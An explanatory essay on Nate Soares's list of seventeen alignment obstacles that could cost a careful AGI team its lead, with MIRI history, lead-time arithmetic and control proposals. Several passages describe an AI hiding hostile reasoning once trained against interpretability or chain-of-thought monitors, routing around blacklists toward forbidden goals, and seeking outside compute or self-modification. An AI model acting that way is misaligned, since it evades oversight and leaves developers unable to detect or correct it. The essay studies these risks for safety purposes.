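# Nate Soares's list of things that could force an AI team to burn its lead

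## Where the list came from and what it asks

In July 2017, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, listed seventeen ways that alignment problems could delay a team that had nearly built artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means an AI that can learn and reason across most domains at human level or above, and alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers intend. Each item describes something the developers could discover about their own system that would make them stop and redo a large part of it. Soares posted the list five years later as *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead* (2022).

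A project's lead is the amount of time it is ahead of its nearest competitor. A team burns its lead when it uses up that time on work that does not make its system more capable, such as finding and fixing a safety problem. If a project is eight months ahead and a fix takes ten months, the competitor catches up two months before the fix is finished, and the competitor may not make the fix at all.

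### A request from a funder

Soares had been running MIRI for two years when he wrote the list. He introduced himself as its new executive director in *I am Nate Soares AMA*, an online question session in June 2015, and kept the job until 2023, when MIRI announced that he had become its president. The institute was founded in 2000 and spent its early years as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, mostly explaining why smarter-than-human AI could be dangerous. In 2013 it changed its name and turned to highly theoretical technical research.

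Nick Beckstead, a program officer at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, asked for the list. He had been the main investigator for a $500,000 grant that Open Philanthropy made to MIRI in 2016 despite strong reservations. Its reviewers thought MIRI had made limited progress on its theoretical programme. Its technical advisers largely agreed that the programme was especially unlikely to help if powerful AI arrived within twenty years through deep learning, the training of large neural networks. In its write-up of the grant, Open Philanthropy also described MIRI as unusually worried about catastrophic accidents and pessimistic about finding safety measures that are both robust and general.

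Soares mentions only that Beckstead asked him during a conversation. Beckstead may have heard that pessimism and wanted to know what it consisted of. That would fit the scenario, which involves deep learning, the case in which the advisers expected least from MIRI's mathematics.

There is no sign that the list influenced any funding. In November 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, by far the largest contribution the institute had received, according to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017). Open Philanthropy remained sceptical of the research, but its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) gives two main reasons for the grant. An outside researcher had reviewed MIRI's work on "logical induction" very favourably, and Open Philanthropy had by then made several other grants in the field, so a large one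 would look less like an endorsement.

The items on the list date from 2017, but the preface dates from 2022 and is much gloomier. MIRI began a new, engineering-heavy research push in 2017, and in December 2020 Soares wrote that it had largely failed. Over the next two years, he and his colleagues put more of their background views in writing. The list appeared in July 2022 on LessWrong, a web forum where much of the discussion of AI risk takes place, with a copy on the Effective Altruism Forum. Rob Bensinger, who works on MIRI's communications, helped with a very light edit.

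### The DeepAI scenario

Soares imagines a group, DeepAI, that has pushed to get an AGI as fast as it reasonably could. It now more or less understands how to build something very good at general learning and at reasoning across domains. DeepAI believes that if it cared only about speed, it could have the system recursively self-improving within a year, using each gain in capability to make itself more capable again. Soares stipulates that DeepAI is right about this. He also stipulates that the present system is not a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, and does not yet have the resources to be dangerous.

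The stipulated year sets a deadline, because any reckless group that reaches the same point is about twelve months from a system that improves itself. DeepAI is still free to stop and work on its current system, since that system cannot yet hurt anyone. Everything on the list happens between the group having a working system and having one it should be afraid to run.

For concreteness, Soares assumes that the system extends the AI methods of the day. It relies heavily on neural networks, end-to-end training and reinforcement learning. In end-to-end training, engineers supply the inputs and a measure of success, and the training process works out everything in between. Reinforcement learning adjusts a system so that it earns more of a numerical reward. Because nobody writes the system's internals by hand, the programmers know how they trained it and how well it scores, but they have to find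 out afterwards how it gets its results. A good part of the list starts from this problem. As a forecast, the sketch has aged fairly well, since developers in 2026 still train neural networks end to end and then apply reinforcement learning. It doesn't mention the huge stock of human writing that today's models train on first, which may affect how foreign their internals turn out to be.

Soares asks what DeepAI might discover about the system that would force the team to "stop and redesign (and/or recode, and/or retrain) large parts" of it. Below, "redesign" means any of the three. The question covers only problems that the team notices, and Soares claims that fixing them will take a chunk of time. Small bugs don't count, because a team can fix those without a redesign.

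He calls the items "highly disjunctive", meaning that any one of them would be enough by itself to force the team to burn its lead. His argument therefore isn't weakened by the fact that most of them will probably never happen. He gives no probabilities, but as an illustration, if each of the seventeen independently had a one-in-ten chance of happening, DeepAI would run into at least one about 83 per cent of the time. The items are plainly not independent, because an opaque system would cause many of them together and a transparent one would prevent most of them, so the true figure could be well below what this calculation suggests.

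Many of the items are short, detailed stories. Soares concedes that each added detail makes a story less likely to come true as told, but the details are meant to illustrate a wider class of failure. He compares the effect to the gap, familiar to programmers, between thinking "I can just code X" and learning how much it takes to get X right. He finds some items more plausible than others, and the list does not feel complete to him.

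### What the title can mislead a reader about

All seventeen items on Soares's list concern the AI system itself. None involves the other things that can use up a company's lead, such as investors who want a product to sell, senior researchers who leave for a rival, a government that orders a halt, or a competitor's launch that disrupts the plan. One item includes hostile outsiders, who might trick or blackmail the system once it is out in the world, but the time still goes into hardening the system. The last item comes closest to being an exception. In it, the operators abandon their plan for using the AGI and choose another, but they do so because the plan would have required the system to think in ways that are unsafe or that the team cannot make work in time.

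A technical discovery can't by itself force a team to delay, though the title uses that word. A corner-cutting project, one that builds the most capable system it can as fast as it can and does no safety work, could make the same discovery as DeepAI and carry on. Soares is in effect describing the delays of a team that has already decided not to run a system it can't trust. He doesn't address whether a real company would stick to that decision if its money were running out or a rival were a few weeks behind.

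Soares himself says that the list leaves out two other reasons why alignment is hard, beyond the months a team could lose. One is the easy temptations a team would have to resist, and the other is the difficulty of finding a viable deployment strategy, a way of using the finished system that achieves what the team built it for. He gives no examples of the temptations, but a warning elsewhere in the post suggests one. Removing the symptoms of a fault is usually far easier than removing its cause, so a team short of time could remove only the symptoms, which would silence its alarms, and believe the system is safe.

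Readers also noticed the gaps. One asked in the comments for a paragraph on the other big areas that the list does not sample. Another had tried to summarise the post and kept thinking of more ways for things to go wrong, without finding a principle that would generate them. That seems a fair description of the list's limits, since it gives examples but no theory of how many more there are. A reader therefore cannot use it to estimate how much time a real project would lose.

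### The preface of 2022

By the time Soares published the list, he thought it was narrow. In the preface he describes it as obviously one person's work, made up of the first things that came to mind on a particular day. He also complains that people have misread his examples before. When he needs examples on the spot, he tends to give three similar ones and hopes people will generalise from them. Instead, they conclude that he is fixated on that narrow set of possibilities and must hold other strange beliefs that imply the future will turn out that way.

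The complaint is reasonable, but it limits what the list can show. If every item is only a sample, then proving that one of them could never happen does not refute Soares's position, but the seventeen items also can't be much evidence of how often such trouble would occur. They are more useful as a guide to the kind of trouble he has in mind.

His larger worry is that the list makes the situation look too good. A reader could conclude that an AGI will be mostly easy to align apart from three or four of the lettered problems. He expects the real failure to be "earlier and more embarrassing". He imagines a team with a "big pile of tensors" (the arrays of numbers that make up a neural network) and some interpretability tools, which read what a model is computing from its internal activity. The tools give the team glimpses of the system's shallower thoughts, which show that it is trying to kill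 everyone. The programmers cannot change this directly, and they would not know what to change if they could.

That predicament differs from the ones in the list, and it changes what a team can do with a lead. Most of the 2017 items describe a slow, unpleasant repair that somebody could in principle plan, and a team with ten spare months might finish it. In the 2022 picture nobody has a repair to carry out, and the team may be no closer to one after ten months. Soares returned to the underlying point in February 2023, in MIRI's *What I mean by “alignment is in large part about making cognition aimable…”*. He writes that most of the alignment problem lies in pointing powerful cognition at anything at all, and that choosing the target is the smaller part. He adds that he does not assume a practical AI will have one neat objective at its centre that its developers could replace with their own.

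The helpless team's one remaining option is to train the system against the tool. Whenever the tool shows a hostile thought, the training process applies a penalty and adjusts the network so that the tool shows such thoughts less often. But the penalty can fall either because the hostile thinking stops or because it continues in a form the tool doesn't detect, and the training process can't distinguish between the two. Soares predicts the second outcome, with the team training fairly directly against interpretability until the system is planning where nobody can see it.

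*The Story So Far*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a toy example of the mechanism. Suppose a network represents "cat" by the numbers 0.8, 0 and 0.35, and its trainers penalise any thought that points in that direction. The network ends up representing "cat" by other numbers and continues to think about cats without penalty. The trainers could wait until training is over, when the representations can no longer change so easily. But the system's habits of thought formed under the original rewards, so if one path is blocked, the system may find a way around it, for example through related concepts that the tool never covered.

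Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, gave much the same warning in 2022. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) quotes the passage, in which he wrote that training against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly produces more aligned thoughts and partly produces unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. His version is a little more cautious than Soares's because it leaves open how large each part is, which only experiments can settle.

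Developers have since gained a second way to monitor their models, the chain of thought (the "CoT" of that title), which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The same worry applies to it. In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advised developers to prefer, all else equal, not to train this reasoning to "look nice", since monitoring it only works while it reflects what the model is doing. The advice covers text rather than internal activity, and "all else equal" leaves developers a lot of discretion, but it recognisably expresses a milder form of Soares's concern.

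Whether to train against detectors is still in dispute. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* tentatively argues for training against some of them, provided that they are strong and varied and that developers keep others out of training to check the result. A team can only follow that advice if it has several ways of looking inside its system that do not all fail together. The team in Soares's preface has only one tool, so training against it would leave the team with no way to check the result.

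## The seventeen obstacles and why each would cost months

DeepAI's programmers could usually at least describe what had gone wrong, unlike the team in the preface. Soares labels the obstacles (a) to (q) without sorting them, but they fall fairly naturally into five groups based on what the team is trying to do when the trouble starts.

### Seeing what the system thinks

In item (a), the programmers want alarms that go off when the system has a kind of thought they don't want, such as a plan to mislead them. An alarm needs a pattern in the system's activity to recognise, and the programmers may not find one for a long time. The thoughts may be too convoluted for a simple classifier. They may arise from interactions between many scattered parts, so that the team has to redesign the system to collect them in one place. The system may also control its own internal language and change it faster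 than the tools can follow, and slowing that change may cripple the system. Even if the thoughts are readable, the code may have nowhere to attach a monitor, or may run intolerably slowly with one attached. The programmers would then have to reorganise much of the code without changing what it does.

In item (h), the team wants to track how much computing power and memory the system spends on each of its internal subgoals, but the same opacity makes this difficult. Soares (2017) explained why a team would want to track this in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, the transcript of a talk at Google from a few months before the list. A system with a modest overall task can contain subprocesses that each maximise something else, such as efficient use of memory. If the developers can't tell which subprocesses are doing this, a safe overall objective may not help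 them.

In item (k), the programmers have already spent months deciphering particular thoughts one at a time, and they want to make the whole system more transparent and easier to debug. But adding a basic alarm to one component violates an assumption that some distant component relied on. They can either separate the components by hand and give up on end-to-end training, or retrain the system to make its internals more modular. Soares expects either option to take many months.

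### Restricting what it thinks about

In item (b), Soares imagines a team that wants to forbid a domain of reasoning (a blacklist) or permit only certain domains (a whitelist), either for safety or because irrelevant reasoning is confusing the system. In the Google talk, he had suggested whitelisting as a possible safety measure, with the permitted domains excluding any thought about whether the system will be shut down. But the team in item (b) built its system without boundaries between domains, so it would have to re-architect and retrain the system to add a blacklist or whitelist.

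Simple blacklists run into a problem MIRI's researchers call the nearest unblocked strategy. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in Arbital's online encyclopedia of alignment ideas, defines it roughly this way: if a system rates action X as best and its developers add a penalty that covers X, the highest-rated action will then probably be X′, the one most like X that doesn't trigger the penalty.

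The entry's example is an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it starts planning to give people heroin, so the programmers add a penalty for that, and it switches to cocaine. They penalise every prohibited drug, and it plans research into a new one. They penalise forcibly drugging people, and it plans to build a separate machine to do it, then to pay humans to do it, then to run an advertising campaign so that people take heroin voluntarily. After one more penalty it goes back to helping with the garbage, and all seems well. It keeps getting more intelligent until nobody can edit it against its will, and then it finds that it could alter human brains to produce their own opiates. The programmers never changed the goal that made drugging people attractive.

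According to Arbital, for this to happen the system has to be searching for whatever satisfies some criterion, the domain has to be too rich for anyone to list every close variant of a forbidden action, and the developers have to be unable to specify exactly what they value. In noughts and crosses, a programmer could forbid the centre square and check that no other square is equivalent to it. Nobody can check the real world that way, so the entry recommends whitelists.

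Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, agreed in a comment on the entry that maximising X with ad hoc exceptions "looks totally doomed". He doubted that reasonable people would build such a thing, and took the problem as an argument against giving an AI an explicit, directly defined goal. The entry's author suspected that Christiano's preferred designs would show the same behaviour once someone worked them out in detail. Christiano's answer is good for a team still choosing a design, but it doesn't help DeepAI much, because DeepAI has a nearly finished system and would have to start again to take the advice.

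More sophisticated blacklists can block thinking that the system needs. If the system is forbidden to think about ways to deceive humans, it may lose the ability to ask its programmers clarifying questions, presumably because asking a clear question requires predicting what would mislead the listener. In another of Soares's examples, the team stops the system from thinking too hard about geopolitics, and it stops thinking altogether. The team later discovers that one part of the system had been managing a crucial internal resource by making another part consider hypothetical geopolitics questions.

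In item (g), the programmers want to remove "argmaxing", or unlimited optimisation, from inside the system. Soares's example in the talk is the broom in Disney's *Fantasia*. It only has to fill one cauldron, but if it maximises the probability that the cauldron is full, it will keep fetching water even when it is 99.9 per cent sure, in case there is a leak. A subprocess told to save as much memory as possible could behave similarly. DeepAI would have trouble finding all such processes, and limiting one might break a distant part of the system.

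Item (i) covers any other safety feature the team might want to add, such as a limit on the system's side effects or a tripwire that shows when it has crossed some line. Soares names no new obstacle here but refers back to the earlier ones.

### Pointing it at a goal

In item (c), the operators realise that the system's internal objectives differ from their own. In the talk, Soares explained how this could happen even when the training target is simple and strict. Natural selection optimised human brains only for passing on genes, yet people want love, good food and beauty for their own sake, and they use birth control.

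Suppose DeepAI wants a nanofabricator, a machine that builds things at the molecular scale. Its AI system became capable by training on many objectives in environments where the reward rose gradually as it got closer to success. Huge amounts of data made those gradual rewards possible, and the programmers have no other way to give the system an objective. They have no such data for a nanofabricator. Nobody has built one, and there are few near misses to grade, so the team can't tell the system that one design is slightly better than another. Soares writes that this stops the project.

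The team might then try to use concepts the system has already learned. Its model of the world may well contain one that corresponds to "nanofabricator", but the programmers have no interface for searching its concepts, and building one takes a lot of refactoring and some redesign. Once they have the interface, they find the concepts opaque. They keep selecting something that is not quite a nanofabricator, and the system pursues wrong approaches until they develop translation tools. The concepts may also keep changing during the search, so the programmers need a way to keep them stable.

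Even after finding the right concept, the team would have to make the system pursue it. The system is good at getting reward, and a pointer to a concept is not a reward. The system has many processes that together happen to raise the predicted reward, with no central optimiser to which the programmers could attach the concept. For example, one subsystem may store its results in a certain place because a second subsystem checks there when pursuing reward. When the second subsystem pursues nanofabricators instead, it stops checking there, and the connection fails. The programmers would have to find and repair many such connections.

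Finally, the system may lack the concept the team needs. It developed its internal language by learning to predict its observations, and that language may have no short description of a goal that depends on human values. The team would then have to retrain the system before it could represent what they want.

Soares argued in April 2017 that a system could understand a request in English, such as DeepAI asking for a nanofabricator, without adopting it as its objective. It can learn a great deal about human language as part of its model of the world and use that knowledge to pursue the objective it already has. That is true, but a system that understands the request, as language models can, makes several of the steps above much easier, particularly finding the concept. His claim that the concept is hard to attach to the system's goal has held up better. In the 2023 post for MIRI, he predicted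 that the first artificial minds would be a "terrible spaghetti-code mess" whose eventual behaviour depends on how they resolve their internal tensions. He thought that giving such a mind anything like a stable place for a goal would take a mastery of cognition that developers are very unlikely to acquire just by trying to build a mind.

In item (d), the team tries to get around some of this by having the system ask humans questions at important moments. DeepAI's system has no hooks for that, and once the team adds them, it asks far too many questions or far too few. It may not understand human psychology well enough to know what to ask, or may be unable to put its subtler questions in terms people can follow. It may also be too limited to generalise sensibly from the answers. Making it smarter would fix that last problem but would also make it unsafe to run.

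Items (e) and (f) are opposites. In (e), the system pursues goals at every level, and the developers want it to be "approval-directed" instead. Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, an essay by Christiano, describes an agent that estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each possible action after long thought, and takes the one with the highest expected rating. A mistake in setting up such an agent should make it lazy or unhelpful, whereas a mistake in a goal could set it against its users. To get the full benefit, its internal decisions have to be approval-directed too. It should perform a calculation because the overseer would approve of performing it, since an agent that merely tries to maximise approval may exploit errors in the ratings. Christiano concedes that a black-box search for capable agents gives its designers little control over how those agents make decisions. DeepAI's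 end-to-end training is close enough to such a search that (e) looks like a very large refactor, and Soares wonders whether it is possible at all.

In (f), the system starts as a mess. The developers want every computation to have a known purpose and a second system to check that each subprocess sticks to its purpose, which also requires a long refactor.

### Faults in how it reasons

Five items describe a system that thinks badly in some specific way. In (j), the team wants accurate beliefs about X and effective pursuit of goal Y, but improving either one makes the other worse, for no better reason than how the system happens to work inside. Item (m) is a human-like bias severe enough that the team can't deploy the system. In Soares's example, sour grapes, the system lowers its estimate of how good achieving a goal would be whenever it learns that the goal is difficult. The components that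 learn from observation were trained end to end and don't keep "how likely" apart from "how good", so the programmers have no single place to correct the bias. In (o), the team finds a flaw in a very basic concept while preparing the system for its pivotal action, the task meant to stop anyone else from destroying the world with another AGI. Changing the concept means retraining and then carrying the change through everything built on it.

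Item (l) concerns faults that appear only when the team makes the system more capable. One involves the sentence "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists." Suppose the sentence is true. Its condition is then met, so Santa Claus exists. This shows that if the sentence is true, Santa Claus exists, which is exactly what the sentence states. The sentence is therefore true, and Santa Claus exists. The same argument works for any conclusion. Logicians have ways to block it, but a system that learned to reason by trial and error may not, and could convince itself of anything.

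The other faults under (l) are less exotic. The system may have a basic drive, comparable to hunger, to use memory chips efficiently, which may distort its advice about the real world. It may have strong incentives to move its computation onto outside machines. It may have managed its resources by setting itself small scheduling goals, and start setting itself the goal of large, unsafe self-modifications as it acquires more advanced concepts. Or it may have an internal market that allocates credit among its parts, in which a few cliques become so rich as resources grow that the whole system stops working properly. In most of these cases, the system worked at the lower level because its parts were in a delicate balance, so passing every test at that level is weak evidence about the next one. DeepAI may have to repeat some repairs each time it scales up.

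In item (n), the team would be tempted to let the system modify itself without restriction, because it could then repair many of its own faults. But the changes would be too fast, too extensive or too opaque for people to review. DeepAI would first have to redesign the system so that it could make limited repairs without full recursive self-improvement.

### Using it in the world

In item (p), the plan puts the system where hostile people can reach it, and the team discovers that the system is easy to trick, blackmail or confuse into revealing its secrets. Hardening it takes many months. Soares's comparison with computer security suggests why. A program may have a dozen weaknesses that aren't serious in ordinary use, but an intelligent attacker can find them all and chain them together.

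In item (q), the team's plan needs a kind of thinking that the team can't get safely or in time, so they have to abandon it and rebuild the system for a different pivotal action. Soares's example of such thinking is deep psychological modelling of humans. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes one possible fallback, an AI that may model minds only in simple, approved ways. This AI could still be extremely good with material objects and technology, which would be enough for some pivotal tasks. But the fallback would probably make item (d) worse, because a system that can't model people in any depth will have trouble knowing what to ask them.

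### Why detection is only half the work

Soares assumes that DeepAI finds these faults, and expects correcting them to take a chunk of time anyway. A team in a hurry could instead remove each symptom as a detector picks it up. But the root cause would remain, and the surviving symptoms would be the ones no detector covers, much like the happiness AI's later drug plans. Eventually the detectors would pick up nothing, even though the system was no safer than before.

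To explain why fixing the root cause takes so long, Soares compares adding a feature to Twitter with adding it to a minimal Twitter clone that a programmer wrote in an afternoon. The real Twitter takes longer because the feature has to fit in with everything else. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, describes the same experience under the name "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Altering one input to a model can shift the weight it gives to all the others. If a component has adapted to a badly calibrated signal, correcting the signal can make the component perform worse. Sometimes a system reaches a deadlock in which improving any single part makes the whole worse. This makes Soares's geopolitics story seem more plausible, though the Google engineers were writing about much simpler prediction systems and did not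 measure how long repairs took. They also found that scrapping a tangled data pipeline and starting again, while a major investment, could speed up later work. If that holds for an AGI, a team might win back some of the time it spends on a redesign.

Soares's other comparison is with space probes. His impression was that most catastrophic software failures in space happen not through a crash but when a module that normally works produces a wrong but plausible output at a bad moment, and the error spreads. *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, Prokop's NASA review of 55 incidents between 1962 and 2023, mostly in aerospace, largely supports him. The software produced wrong output in 85 per cent of the incidents and stopped producing output in only 15 per cent. Rebooting would have fixed four of the 55. In 40 per cent of cases the problem was missing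 code, often because nobody had foreseen the situation.

Soares had argued in the talk that a smarter-than-human AI resembles a space probe because engineers can send a correction only if the parts that receive and apply it still work. This applies to the finished system on its first real deployment, but much less to DeepAI's current system, which the team can stop, inspect and retrain as often as it likes. The comparison is therefore a reason to spend months repairing the faults on the list before launching, though it doesn't show how many months the team will need.

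### Seventeen risks or one

NASA sometimes has three teams write the same program independently and lets the versions vote, on the theory, as Soares put it, that they are unlikely to have a bug in the same place. Prokop cites a 1990 experiment in which separately written programs failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Calling the seventeen items "highly disjunctive" can lead to a similar mistake of assuming independence, because a long list makes a delay nearly certain only if the items are largely independent.

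Suppose again that each item has a one-in-ten chance of happening. Suppose also that each one that happens takes four months to repair, which is an invented figure, and that the team makes its repairs one at a time. The items are independent in the left-hand column, while in the right-hand column they share a single cause, so either all of them happen or none does.

| Invented example | Independent items | One shared cause |
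|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one fault | 83% | 10% |
| Average delay | 6.8 months | 6.8 months |
| Chance of a delay over 12 months | 8% | 10% |
| Chance of a 68-month delay | practically zero | 10% |

Both columns have the same average, but the left-hand team should plan on a few modest repairs, while the right-hand team will probably need none, though it may face a disaster.

The seventeen obstacles don't seem to be independent. Soares explains (g), (h) and (i) by referring back to earlier items, and presents (k) as a generalisation of them. Most of the others are hard because the system's internals are opaque and entangled. The exceptions include (p) and (q), since even a perfectly transparent system could be gullible or unsuited to the operators' plan. Items (e) and (f) can hardly both happen, because one requires a system that pursues goals throughout and the other requires a mess.

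Both numbers in the right-hand column need changing, though. If Soares is right that the first such minds will be a mess by default, the chance of the shared cause is far above 10 per cent. And 68 months counts the same work many times over, because a team that rebuilt its system to be transparent and modular, as in (k), would find alarms, resource tracking and limits on optimisation much easier to add. His case is therefore best read as a prediction of one long and likely rebuild, plus a few separate problems. How long the rebuild would take depends mainly on how unreadable the system is when the team starts, and hardly at all on how many items the list has.

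## How long a lead a careful project needs, and what could take it away

A rebuild that takes many months does little harm if nobody else is close to AGI, but MIRI expects it to be fatal if a less careful group is right behind. According to a comment under Soares's post, he and Yudkowsky expect the first developers to meet many problems like those on the list. They therefore expect that aligning the system will add a lot of development time, and that by default a reckless group will overtake the careful one. To avoid this, according to the comment, a project has to be highly safety-conscious. It also needs enough of an advantage in resources, including ideas it has discovered and kept to itself, to reach AGI more than a year ahead. And its secrecy and security have to be good enough that it doesn't lose the lead as soon as it has one.

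### Half as long again, or two years

In February 2017, five months before Soares wrote the list, Yudkowsky estimated on an Arbital page how much extra time a careful project needs. He compares two projects with the same ideas and similar computing power. One cuts every corner and produces an unaligned superintelligence, while the other hurries where it can but takes enough care to keep its chance of success above 25 per cent. Yudkowsky claims that the careful project will ordinarily need at least 50 per cent more time or two more years, whichever is less.

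Suppose the corner-cutting path takes 36 months. Half of that is 18 months, which is less than two years, so the careful project needs 54 months. A corner-cutting rival that starts 12 months later finishes at month 48, six months before the careful leader. To finish first, the leader would need a lead of more than 18 months.

| Corner-cutting path | Minimum extra time for the careful project | Outcome if the careful project leads by 12 months |
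|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 6 months | Careful project finishes 6 months ahead |
| 24 months | 12 months | Tie |
| 36 months | 18 months | Rival finishes 6 months ahead |
| 60 months | 24 months | Rival finishes 12 months ahead |

DeepAI is about a year from a self-improving system, but the top row offers it little reassurance. Yudkowsky's figure is for a whole project done carefully from start to finish, whereas DeepAI has gone as fast as it reasonably could and still has repairs to make.

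Most of Soares's reasons come from engineering outside AI. Much of the cost of a rocket goes into keeping it from exploding. NASA has produced almost bug-free code for some projects, at a hundred times the usual cost per line. Surgeons presumably take longer to operate on people than they would on large plants if killing a tenth of the plants were acceptable. Careful work takes longer because the team tests more deeply, adds components, goes through longer chains of approval and has to turn down easy solutions.

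Some delays would be specific to AGI. The careful team can't let the system optimise large parts of itself, so people have to do work that a rival can leave to its AGI. The team may want a separate AI, trained on different data, to inspect the main one. If a person has to approve every major step, the whole system can move only as fast as that person. The team also has to over-engineer everything, because nobody knows in advance which part will fail, just as nobody knew that the space shuttle's O-rings would.

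Yudkowsky had trouble imagining how anyone who accepted that alignment is neither automatic nor trivial could object to this. But he chose his comparisons from fields where failure has serious consequences and everyone knows that safety takes time. A corner-cutting AI company also needs a system that follows instructions and doesn't keep breaking, so it will do some of the same work as a careful one. It seems safe to say that care takes longer, but the 50 per cent figure is much less certain, because he based it on analogy and offered no measurements.

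### What protects a lead

*Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* is Yudkowsky's answer to an AI researcher who asked him what a good AGI project would look like. It lists six qualities and describes weak and strong versions of each. Yudkowsky wrote it in November 2017, and MIRI published it in May 2022. Unlike Soares's list, it covers the people who could take a lead away.

| Quality | What Yudkowsky counts as adequate | Main threat it guards against |
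|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Everyone up to the board understands the danger, and the board accepts that engineers may be ready to erase the disks if it tries to release the AI | Owners and directors |
| Closure (keeping ideas and code private) | Everyone accepts secrecy and sees only what they need | Staff who publish or share ideas |
| Opsec (protection against theft) | Major governments can't quietly steal the code without an unusual effort | Spies and thieves |
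| Commitment to the common good | Leaders put not harming humanity ahead of their own good ideas | Leaders or governments that would use the AGI for themselves |
| Alignment mindset | The technical lead can invent new safety measures and has the power to insist on them | The team's own complacency |
| Resources | The project is two years ahead of anyone else | Rival projects |

His example of an owner problem was Elon Musk, who was then on OpenAI's board and in December 2015 had apparently wanted to open-source superhuman AI. Governments are harder to guard against. The highest grade for command requires that no local authority could step in and undo the safety measures, and Yudkowsky had no idea how a project could move towards that without making things worse.

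Yudkowsky's lowest grade for resources is enough money and talent to attract more. The next is a project the size of Facebook's AI lab, which could reach an unusual goal a year or more before the field unless Demis Hassabis of DeepMind decided to get there first. Yudkowsky calls a two-year lead adequate. His Arbital claim caps the minimum delay at two years, so a project with that lead could absorb the minimum delay however long its path was. Beyond this he imagines a single project that good researchers want to join, and a global Manhattan Project, which he labels "unrealistic", that could spend ten extra years on alignment.

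At the lowest level of closure, researchers can decline to publish "at moderate personal cost", although somebody always objects that another group will publish the same idea in six months. In a better project, some of the staff work in a closed group with the leadership's approval. Adequate closure covers everyone and limits what an employee can take to a rival. If two projects merge, the combined project is only as closed as the less closed of the two.

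The lowest grade of operational security is that "random people are not allowed to wander through the building". Encryption and non-disclosure agreements are the next grade up. An adequate project screens its staff as a government would for a security clearance, and keeps its code in a guarded server room with no connection to outside networks. Military-grade protection would be better still, but Yudkowsky expected any attempt to get it to backfire, because the project would also have to trust whoever provided it.

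These standards are so strict because Yudkowsky expects the project to spend at least a year with an AGI that it can't yet align well enough for a pivotal action. During that year, anyone with the code could remove the safeties, run the system at full power and destroy the world. DeepAI's year is different because a reckless group would still need that time to reach self-improvement. Suppose a project is 24 months ahead and has 18 months of safety work left. If a rival steals the code after three months, the project loses its whole lead, and the rival can skip the safety work. Leaked ideas would be nearly as bad, since Yudkowsky thought they could let another group build an unalignable AGI with a tenth of the labour.

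Extra time is also of little use to a team that doesn't understand its system. MIRI's strategy summary from December 2017, which Rob Bensinger quotes in the comments under Yudkowsky's document, works backwards from a good future. Humanity would need a stable period to decide what it wants, and before that it would need to end the immediate danger from AGI. MIRI thought the most likely way to end the danger was an aligned AGI with only the capabilities needed for a few science and engineering tasks. Building one would require an adequate project with a technological edge and developers who understood how all the parts of their system worked together. They would have to choose a suitable design early, because MIRI did not expect most approaches to be alignable later "without long, multi-year delays". On that estimate, even a two-year lead could be too short for DeepAI.

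Yudkowsky thought that no existing project qualified and that alignment mindset was the hardest quality to get. He admitted that in practice a project would more or less have to trust him or Soares to supply it. This is a serious weakness in the scheme as a public standard, because outsiders have no independent way to check for alignment mindset, which he considered decisive.

### Testing a project against the list

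A reader can test a particular company against Soares's list by picking an obstacle, estimating how long the repair would take, and asking whether the company could absorb the delay. If a company were 12 months ahead and needed ten months to rebuild its system to make it transparent (item k), it would have two months left. If it then found that outsiders could easily blackmail the system (item p) and needed four months to harden it, it would finish two months behind its rival.

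The subtraction assumes that nothing else happens during those 14 months. But the board might not accept more than a year without a better product, engineers might leave and take the project's secrets with them, or somebody might copy the half-repaired system. Any of these could use up the lead before the first repair is finished.

The exercise depends on the guess of ten months. One reader of Soares's post thought even "the code must be refactored" was too optimistic, because the team might have no workable plan and burn its lead in brainstorming sessions. The team in Soares's preface is in that position, and no lead would be long enough for it.

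### Working with a shorter lead

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, is more hopeful about what a careful company could do with a modest lead. In *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, Karnofsky (2022) imagines a company called Magma that could build transformative AI within a year and has six months to two years to prepare before anyone else is likely to deploy it. Magma has to weigh "action risk", the chance that its own AI is misaligned, against "inaction risk", the chance that someone less careful deploys transformative AI while Magma waits.

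Magma's AI can be useful before every repair is finished. Magma can train deliberately limited systems, have different AIs check one another, and use AIs to speed up alignment research. The AIs could also find security holes before a hostile AI does, or help governments detect dangerous projects. If Magma finds a safety method that works, it can share the method with competitors so that their catching up is less dangerous. If its tests reveal a serious problem, it can use the evidence to argue for a slowdown everywhere. Karnofsky concludes that the risk is "serious but not inevitable".

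Karnofsky's optimism depends on the early systems being safe enough to help, and several of Soares's obstacles would prevent that. It also reflects a different starting point, because in *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* he sees a nontrivial chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field of AI safety hardly grows. He prefers the word "playbook" to "plan" because a plan suggests that people will almost certainly fail without one. Successful but careful AI projects are one of the playbook's four kinds of intervention, though he acknowledges that many of his readers think such projects do more harm than good.

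One such reader argued that a careful company has to attract investors and talent, and so ends up opposing any rule that would slow it down much. The reader guessed that Anthropic's existence had already brought powerful AI forward by three to five months. Karnofsky replied that releasing a product some months early is very different from bringing transformative AI forward by the same amount. Neither could measure the effect. But if the reader was even partly right, a careful project that builds a lead also takes away time that it and everyone else needed before powerful AI arrives.

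In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, sorted the options into lettered plans by how much delay politics would allow. *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project that he co-wrote, uses the same letters. Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* summarises the plans. Under Plan A, the United States and China agree to hold back superintelligence until 2040. Plan B is to sabotage China. Under Plan C, the leader burns some of its lead on safety. Plan D is a race at full speed, and Plan S is an indefinite halt.

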